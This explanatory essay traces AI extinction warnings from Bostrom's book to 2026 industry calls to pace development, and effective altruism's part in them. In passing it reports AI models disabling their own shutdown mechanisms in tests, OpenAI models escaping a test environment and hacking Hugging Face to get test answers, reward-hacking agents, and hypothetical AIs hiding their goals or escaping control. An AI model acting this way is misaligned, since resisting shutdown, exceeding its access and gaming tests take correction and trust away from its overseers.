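# Warnings of human extinction from AI in public debate, and the part played by effective altruism

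## What the extinction warning says and what effective altruism is

Warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) are public claims that advanced AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Researchers, campaigners and company heads have made them since about 2014. The warnings became much more prominent in 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and other well-known people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of the organisations behind the warnings have drawn money or staff from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good with money and careers. In public debate, people often conflate the claim about AI with the group of people who make it.

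### The argument for extinction risk

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith probably gives the most careful version of the warning. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, lays out its six premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own, at a price they can afford, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that building systems with the right goals will be much harder than building ones that merely look good enough to release. On his account, some of the faulty systems will seek power over humans, the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

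Popular versions of the warning rely on the same few ideas. One is that goals are hard to specify, because developers do not write a modern AI system's aims line by line. They train it on huge amounts of data and reward the outputs they like, and the result can differ from what they intended. Designers rewarded one agent for leaving few tomatoes that looked unwatered, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from the ones people wanted it to have. The word "goal" need not imply a mind here. *Loss of control*, a guide from the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a self-driving car, whose behaviour is easier to predict if we suppose its goal is to arrive.

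Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits it mainly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A driver who wants to reach another city needs fuel, whichever city it is. Similarly, a system with nearly any long-term goal will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and has more money and computing power. So one can guess some of an AI's intermediate goals without knowing its final goal.

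None of this would matter much in a weak system, so the argument also requires AI to become more capable, perhaps quickly. 80,000 Hours imagines companies running hundreds of millions of copies of one roughly human-level system, a workforce comparable in size to a significant fraction of the world's working-age population. Every copy would have the same hidden flaw. Capabilities could grow even faster if AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

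People would presumably try to fix or switch off a system that went wrong, but the system may resist, because it cannot reach its goal once someone has changed the goal or cut the power. In some controlled tests, models have disabled their own shutdown mechanisms, unprompted, because shutting down would have stopped them from finishing a task. In 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke out of their closed test environment and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to find answers to a cybersecurity test. A more capable system might also hide its goals until nobody could stop it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), a paper that stays neutral on whether the argument succeeds, illustrates the containment problem with engineers who draw a chalk circle around a powerful robot and tell it to stay inside.

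Much of the philosophical dispute is about instrumental convergence. Bostrom makes two claims: power would help an agent reach a wide range of goals, and many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad disputes that the second claim follows from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The extinction argument requires AI systems that drastically lack such values, and he thinks the training failures on record are far too small to show that. 80,000 Hours agrees that conflict might be avoided if AI systems were guaranteed to respect humanity, but replies that developers still can't reliably give a system the goals they intend. It also acknowledges that it has seen no concrete signs of advanced AI systems aiming to disempower humanity, but says such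 signs might not appear early.

AI could also cause a catastrophe through misuse, even if it does what it is told. Samuel Ratnam, a student who works on AI alignment, gives the usual example in 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*: a terrorist cell could ask an AI to build a bioweapon that causes a runaway pandemic. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, separates malicious use from malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says the reviewers think detailed technical answers from AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons, though developers have added safeguards. Progress on alignment could make misuse worse.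 As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, a fully aligned system pursues human goals by definition, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power.

### Existential risk, longtermism and p(doom)

People who write about these dangers mostly speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second part of the definition matters because Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity disempowered, and people could live on in that condition for a very long time. Many people who use the shorter, more frightening word "extinction" have this broader meaning in mind.

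Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. The argument for it is largely arithmetic. If a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average when only the eight billion or so people alive now are counted, and about a million when a trillion future people are included. Brian Berkey, a University of Pennsylvania professor and early supporter of EA who does not accept longtermism, told 34th Street Magazine that on this view global poverty becomes "a rounding error" beside extinction. People can fear AI without being longtermists, because if the chance of catastrophe within a few decades is several per cent, the danger to people alive now is reason enough to worry.

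A person's p(doom) is their own probability of AI catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum, and newspapers began using it in 2023. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his p(doom) below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts his above 95%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and whose work underlies modern neural networks, has given 10–20%. That is at least as high as the figures from EA's two best-known founders, Toby Ord (10%) and William MacAskill (1–10%).

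Such estimates are hard to compare because some people mean extinction and others mean any irreversible loss of control. Time frames also differ, and some people assume that companies will build human-level AI while others include the chance that they won't. AI Impacts, a research group, specified the outcome and time frame when it surveyed AI researchers in 2023, asking about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%, so a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up.

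### Effective altruism

Effective altruism began with charity. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin an expensive coat to save a child from drowning in a pond should also give money to save starving children on the other side of the world. Effective altruists added that donors should compare how much good their money would do in different causes. Training one guide dog in the United States cost around $40,000 in 2013, while surgery in Africa to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, cost under $20, so the price of one dog could keep some 2,000 people from going blind.

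Ord, then a graduate student at Oxford, proposed an organisation called Giving What We Can on a utilitarian web forum in 2007. He and MacAskill formally launched it in 2009. Members pledge at least 10% of their income to the organisations that can use it most effectively, and the early pledge was specifically for fighting poverty in developing countries. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) describes how the movement developed. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in New York in 2007, ranked charities by lives saved or improved per dollar. MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, in 2011 to advise students on careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) opened in February 2012 and gave the movement its name. It runs the main online forum and conferences and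 supports hundreds of university groups. The movement's largest funder grew out of GiveWell, using money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Long called Open Philanthropy, it became Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Unlike most philanthropy, EA compares whole problems before it compares charities. The usual tests are scale (how much better the world would be without the problem), neglectedness (how little money and work the problem already attracts) and tractability (how far extra effort would help). AI does very well on scale if one accepts the extinction argument. It did well on neglectedness too. Evan Osgood, who attended an EA-linked summer programme for teenagers in 2022, learned there that the world had about 100 AI safety researchers, against thousands working to make AI more capable. Tractability is more doubtful, and one objection that 80,000 Hours lists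 to its own view is that the problem might be extremely difficult to solve.

Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. The think tank Rethink Priorities ran the latest survey of the movement in 2024. It received 2,078 responses, roughly 40% fewer than the previous survey in 2022, and probably missed many people who are only loosely involved. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, uses the 2024 survey to describe the movement as 68.8% male, 75% white, 70% left-leaning and 32.4 years old on average. Only 4.5% placed themselves on the right, and almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. The fall in responses doesn't necessarily mean the movement is shrinking. In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA sets a growth target of at least 10–15% for 2026, deliberately below the growth it achieved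 in 2025.

### How AI became a leading cause

By 2016 Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a priority area, and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first on its list of the world's most pressing problems, where it remains. The movement's members shifted toward AI more slowly. In their 2015 survey, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause. According to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, about 70% of respondents in 2024 rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% rated global health and poverty as highly. Asked to divide the movement's resources, they gave 35% to longtermist causes and 36.6% to helping people in the near term, with most of the rest going to animals.

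There are two accounts of how effective altruism's priorities changed. In the more familiar one, they drifted. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* starts in the mid-2000s, when GiveWell and Giving What We Can focused on people already alive. Money from the technology industry then arrived in the 2010s, longtermist arguments spread, and priorities shifted. Berkey remembers it this way, saying that AI catastrophe "wasn't on anyone's mind in the early 2000s" and that he now finds himself far from the movement's centre.

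Gleiberman, who was a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thinks this history is wrong. She spent four years observing the movement's public forums and websites without taking part, gathered over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, using web archives to recover deleted pages. She argues that from its inception EA had a public version about poverty and a core version about existential risk, with AI at its centre, which recruits met as they became more involved. She notes that Ord was already collaborating with Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he came up with Giving What We Can. She also cites a 2011 forum exchange in which a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can approved of talking about lives saved in public while letting "hardcore members hear about x-risk", and a 2015 statement by Yudkowsky that existential risk could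 not be the public face of EA.

Gleiberman's documents are strong evidence that the founders' interest in extinction and AI predated the technology donors. They show much less about ordinary members, and in one of them the same pseudonymous leader guessed that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's general members were interested in existential risk. It seems most likely that the members drifted towards a view several of their leaders already held. Ballan reports that the most engaged respondents still rate AI higher than the less engaged do. That fits Gleiberman's picture of recruits becoming more involved in the movement, but the same difference would appear if the arguments persuaded people who spent time on them, or if the unpersuaded left.

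It is harder to say whether the leaders hid anything. Gleiberman interviewed nobody in the movement, and some of what she found was already public. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later about existential risk. Gleiberman does not doubt that people in EA sincerely believe they are doing good. But Jan Kulveit, who runs an EA-linked summer school, also complained in 2018 that the gap between the public material and what the core believed felt, "with some exaggeration", like a conspiracy or a church. Sebo (2024), a philosopher, makes a much weaker claim than bait and switch. He suggests that EA is partly esoteric because doing the most good means using that ultimate aim to choose other, nearer ones.

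The movement's reputation suffered most from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had become one of EA's biggest donors, partly through a foundation called the FTX Future Fund, and a court later convicted him of fraud. The collapse removed a large source of money for EA and for AI safety research, and it linked the movement to a financial crime. Most members still expected to stay. *Nerds and cool kids* reports that 84% of respondents to a survey at the end of 2022 thought they were likely to still be involved three years later. However, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) found that members' trust in EA's institutions had fallen.

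### Effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers

Journalists often treat these groups as one. The rationalist community formed online and in the Bay Area around Yudkowsky's writing, much of it on LessWrong, and its members share an interest in reasoning well. It discussed AI risk early, and EA partly grew out of the same forums, so many people belong to both. Their priorities can still differ widely. An effective altruist who gives a tenth of her salary for malaria nets may never have read Yudkowsky, and he wrote in 2013 that the parts of EA unrelated to existential risk mattered to him only insofar as they drew people towards "the actual plot".

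AI safety, by contrast, is a field of research that people can work in without joining a movement. Government institutes, universities and AI companies all employ people in it. Many effective altruists have taken jobs at the companies, but plenty of the field's best-known figures come from neither community. Thorstad names Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as AI pioneers who have voiced significant concern about existential risk, and all three had made their names in AI research before EA existed. But Gleiberman counts the AI safety centre at Berkeley, which Russell founded, among the organisations that core effective altruists regard as the best places to give. Researchers can take such money without being effective altruists, though an outsider who follows the grants could easily assume they are.

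## How the warning reached journalists, governments and the public, 2014 to 2026

Philosophers and campaigners were the first to warn the public about extinction risk from AI. Well-known AI scientists joined them in 2023, and by 2026 AI company staff and chief executives were warning about their own products. The requests also changed, from more research in 2015 to a six-month pause in 2023, and then to government help in controlling the speed of the whole industry. Later warnings were not always more frightening. In 2026 more than a thousand AI company employees signed a letter with much milder wording than three of their chief executives had accepted in 2023.

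### Superintelligence and the 2015 research letter

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, has long chapters on how machines might overtake human intelligence and how people might control them. Bostrom wrote mainly for academics and for people who might work on the problem or fund that work. The book is dense, but some of its images are easy to repeat. In one, an AI told to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclips. In another, a flock of sparrows decides to raise an owl as a helper, and most of them fly off to find an egg before anyone has worked out how to tame an owl. Bostrom did not claim that the danger was close. Experts in the surveys he reported gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040.

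Most people who heard the argument heard it from the book's famous readers. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Journalists could print either line without explaining instrumental convergence. But neither man was an AI researcher, so people in the field had an easy reason to ignore them.

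The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped start in 2014, set out to win over the researchers. It held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published an open letter afterwards. The letter recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and came with a list of topics to study. It devoted more space to AI's possible benefits, including the end of disease and poverty, than to its dangers, and it did not mention extinction. Hawking and Musk signed it, but so did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the founders of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who later became one of the warning's best-known critics. Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research grants.

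Press coverage of the letter was more alarming than the letter itself. CNET reported in its headline that experts had signed it to "protect mankind from machines". Within the field, meanwhile, extinction remained an awkward subject. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs in testimony on openparliament.ca that the subject was taboo for most of his time in AI, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He had hoped to find that his colleagues had good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody was thinking about it.

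### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. FLI published its second major letter on AI research later that month. This time the signatories called on all AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. They also posed questions about propaganda, lost jobs and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

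Bengio, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. It had more than 1,000 signatures when newspapers first reported it and eventually more than 30,000. Anyone could add a name through a web form, and in the first days FLI had to remove false signatures added by hoaxers. A more serious weakness was that few people at the leading AI companies had signed, as Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

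Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose research the letter cited, objected that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. He wrote in TIME that he expected everyone to die if companies built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction, and people in the briefing room laughed.

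No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Looking back at the letter three years later, Dawn (2026) reported that earlier calls for a pause had met with little success. The letter clearly failed to change what companies did. However, it made AI risk front-page news for several days, and it showed the next organisers which signatures they lacked.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

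On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a signed statement of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Krueger had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree with it than with a longer letter.

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which risks mattered most or what to do about them. He had decided against "a very large menu" of possible remedies because it would dilute the message. Signing the pause letter had meant accepting a diagnosis, a remedy and a deadline. People could sign the new statement whether they feared engineered pandemics or rogue AI, and whether they supported licensing or opposed all regulation.

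The statement was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many people share concerns about the most severe risks. Its short introduction, quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, said that experts can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about them. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues aren't worried. If they all do this, the whole field looks unworried. A public list corrects that impression because everyone can see the names and knows that everyone else can see them too. Hendrycks called the release a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concern only in private. When he announced the statement on LessWrong in *Statement on AI Extinction*, he hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can hold in public without seeming absurd.

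The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also helped. In 2023 people already knew that a pandemic could upend the world, and governments had agencies and treaties for both dangers. Hendrycks used this comparison in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), noting that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19 and that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A reader who accepted the comparison would naturally want similar measures for AI.

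Read strictly, the sentence is about priorities. A person could sign it while thinking that AI is much less likely than nuclear war to cause a disaster, provided the chance was high enough to deserve serious attention. This distinction disappeared almost at once. The Spokesman-Review's headline, *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*, turned a statement about priorities into a claim about the size of the risk. The centre shared the blame with the newspapers, because its own press release had announced a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

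The organisers chose the signatories at least as carefully as the words. They first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. It then circulated at the major AI companies, where some employees signed. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided hoax signatures like those in March. Its press release named signatories who had written the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, as well as the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio, so nobody could plausibly say that these people did not understand the technology. Professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia also signed.

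The statement's most newsworthy signatories were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had supported the pause. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed, nor did LeCun, who ran its AI research. The chief executives of Google and Microsoft, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, did not sign either, though senior people at both companies did.

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the first day, and news outlets around the world covered it. The centre had presented it as a warning from scientists, in a release headed "Top AI Scientists Warn", but Roose's New York Times headline attributed it to "Industry Leaders". Both descriptions were accurate, and the focus on executives was understandable, since it is strange for companies to keep building a product they call a possible cause of extinction. But that focus meant many readers first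 saw the statement as something AI companies were saying about themselves, and suspicion about the companies' motives followed within days.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the one-sentence statement left out what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them and who should do it. An executive could therefore sign it without promising to do anything differently. Altman had proposals at the time, including licences for the largest models and an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants, but he had made them elsewhere.

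### Britain, from a white paper to Bletchley Park

Official documents record much of what the British government did about AI from the end of March to November 2023. On 29 March, while newspapers were giving the pause letter heavy coverage, the government published a white paper that planned to rely on existing regulators and avoid new laws. Existential risk appears in a box about coordination between regulators, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team would monitor. Officials thought that action aimed at large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would be "premature" and might stifle innovation.

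People who study existential risk were pleased to get even that. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, quoted the phrase approvingly in the response from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He also welcomed the idea of monitoring how much computing power companies use to train their models.

Eight weeks later, on 24 May 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak surprised his guests by turning from AI's economic opportunities to its dangers, and asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war (*Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*,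 2025).

The dates do not quite fit, because the Center for AI Safety published the statement six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen an early version, since the organisers had gathered signatures privately beforehand, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. The official record shows that the government was discussing existential threats with company heads before the public had seen the statement, so its publication cannot have started the change. Publication probably helped Sunak defend the change, though. He shared the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and he announced the summit in June, during a trip to Washington. A few days later he told a London technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about the most extreme risks.

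Sunak had other reasons for wanting a summit. The white paper had already described AI regulation as a chance for Britain to lead the global conversation, and Downing Street made the same point after the May meeting. Britain had no company of its own to rival OpenAI, since Google owned DeepMind, but it could host the talks. The government was already looking for an international role. AI safety provided one, and concern about extinction made it more urgent.

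The change also shows in the purpose the government gave its Foundation Model Taskforce. In the white paper, the taskforce was meant to build British capability and help the country benefit from the technology. By 24 May, with £100 million in initial funding, it was also supposed to advance AI safety. Sunak got the three chief executives to promise that officials could test new models before release, though nobody had agreed what this meant in practice. According to TIME, the government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and officials settled for testing through a chat interface.

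In October the Government Office for Science published a paper on the risks of advanced AI. The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) took its headline from the paper's most striking finding. The officials also reported that many experts considered an existential threat very unlikely, with few plausible routes to it, since an AI would have to gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Being unable to rule out a threat is a weak conclusion, compatible with the white paper's "low probability". But the government had changed its view of how much political attention a low probability deserved.

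The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) said that doom was on the agenda. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, attended, as did Ursula von der Leyen, Musk and Hassabis. TIME reported that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that AI carried both short-term and longer-term risks and that the makers of powerful systems were responsible for their safety. The declaration acknowledges possible "catastrophic" harm but does not use the word "extinction".

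Sunak said the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Gill also judged the summit a success in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government. His main reason was that Sunak had brought so many powerful people together, though Gill doubted that voters would notice.

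The most lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three leading ones before release, and had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. TIME added that the institute often didn't publish its findings and had yet to show that testing made AI systems any safer. Britain still had no binding law on the most powerful models.

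Government interest in the warning also faded. The warning had reached a prime minister within a few months, but his successors and allies did not have to share his interest. At the Paris summit of February 2025, France put investment and opportunity first, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the event as a turn to "boosterism" that exposed deep divisions between governments. In the same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

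### A scenario, a bestseller and a wider coalition

With governments less receptive, the campaigners looked for new audiences and more concrete ways to describe the danger. New speakers included 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. They named human extinction as one possible result of losing control of AI systems, but their request was about employment. They wanted companies to protect staff who raised concerns and to stop using contracts to silence critics.

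One of the 13 was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, an online scenario that describes the next few years almost month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, each generation of models helps build the next, and the company gradually loses the ability to tell whether its systems share its aims. Readers choose between two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing China and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

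"AI 2027" answered a common complaint, that people who warn of extinction never explain how it would happen, by telling a detailed story. The weakness of this format is that detail makes a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

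Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers in September 2025. They meant the title literally, with "it" being superhuman AI built with something like current methods. They asked for an international treaty to stop the work and monitor the advanced chips it requires, rather than for a company policy or a research programme. They filled the book with parables and a story about an AI that escapes. It became a New York Times bestseller and divided reviewers. Effective altruists did not all agree about extinction, and William MacAskill, who co-founded the movement, was disappointed by the book. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not properly updated their old arguments or dealt with criticism of them.

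In October 2025 FLI published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause of at least six months requested in FLI's 2023 letter, the prohibition had no set length.

The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported over 800 signatories when the statement launched on 22 October. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter, which called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, religious leaders, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but not the heads of the leading AI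 companies. FLI's introduction to the statement began with lost jobs, freedom and dignity and mentioned extinction only at the end, which probably made it easier for such different people to agree.

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, lobbied politicians individually. From late 2024 its staff wrote to members of both houses of the British parliament, most of whom they had never met, and offered to brief them on extinction risk. By May 2025 they had briefed more than 70, about a third of whom had publicly backed the group's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By that December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed it. The campaign's text begins with the 2023 extinction statement, which helps because legislators without technical training can point to the Nobel laureates and company heads who signed it. However, the support did not produce a law, and backbench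 politicians risk little by adding their names to a campaign.

### Company staff and chief executives in 2026

"I wish the world had listened in 2023," Krueger, who had initiated the sentence, wrote in Fortune (2026) in March 2026. He now wanted a global shutdown of advanced AI development, and suggested that governments could enforce it by controlling or eliminating the chips that such development depends on. He also wanted companies to commit to stopping if their rivals did the same.

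Some companies were beginning to accept a weaker version of that condition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight. By mid-July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed on outside testing and common standards, while the Trump administration still publicly favoured deregulation. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company.

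The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later, on 28 July. Its signatories all worked at companies building the most advanced models. They wrote that the companies were close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a request reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

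News reports gave different numbers of signatures mainly because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day. Nolan (2026) reported a higher figure a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 on his blog by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Nearly a quarter of those signatories therefore withheld their names, although Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed openly. Perhaps some of the anonymous signatories still feared for their careers, as Krueger's colleagues had.

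The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, if it proved necessary, a request that was easy to misreport. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* told readers that they wanted the government to help slow the release of advanced models. The Decoder reported the request correctly, and also found that the signatories disagreed about what should happen next. As with the 2023 statement, vague wording allowed people with different views to sign. Unlike that statement, the letter made a specific request to a specific government.

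The signatories also explained that they did not slow down themselves because every company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. The 2023 pause letter had asked companies to stop together but gave them no way to check on each other. By 2026 company staff were asking for a way to do this. A sceptic could fairly reply that they were asking for tools nobody had yet built and carrying on as before in the meantime. Altman didn't sign, though he said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down to let society catch up. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company but said it would be needed "at some point in the future".

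On 4 September the lead sponsors of what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety wrote to the AI companies (New York State Assembly, 2026). They described recent misbehaviour by AI models as "a warning shot" and argued that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They did not tell the companies to wait for the federal government. Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic for three years, made his resignation public. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) takes its headline from his description of what AI companies were doing.

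Around 11 September Amodei, Altman and Musk all publicly supported slowing down. Of the three, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, and all three now ran competing companies. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety together, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

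## The case for warning of extinction in public

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Jacob Coxon when Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

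Advocates of public warnings think that anyone who believes AI could cause human extinction should say so. If a factory's engineers privately thought it had a one in ten chance of killing the whole town, few people would accept avoiding alarm as a reason for keeping quiet. The townspeople never agreed to the risk, and they can't object to something they haven't heard about. Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some colleagues had looked at rural property. If insiders are making private plans based on what they know, other people have a fair claim to know it too.

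Researchers can also mislead the public by staying silent. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the group's surveys of AI researchers, points out that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a good reason to relax, but it is false, and outsiders can't easily find that out unless researchers tell them.

Candid estimates of the risk show that several people close to the technology are afraid, but they are much weaker evidence of the real odds. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the estimates other researchers gave around the time of Coxon's resignation. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated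 slowdown. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

### The expected-value argument

Advocates reply that the odds don't have to be high to justify a public warning. The standard way to compare uncertain dangers is to multiply the size of each loss by its probability, which gives its expected value. About 8 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all of them, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. At 10% it is 800 million. These figures let people compare an unfamiliar risk with dangers that governments already handle. They aren't predictions, because in this example either everyone dies or nobody does.

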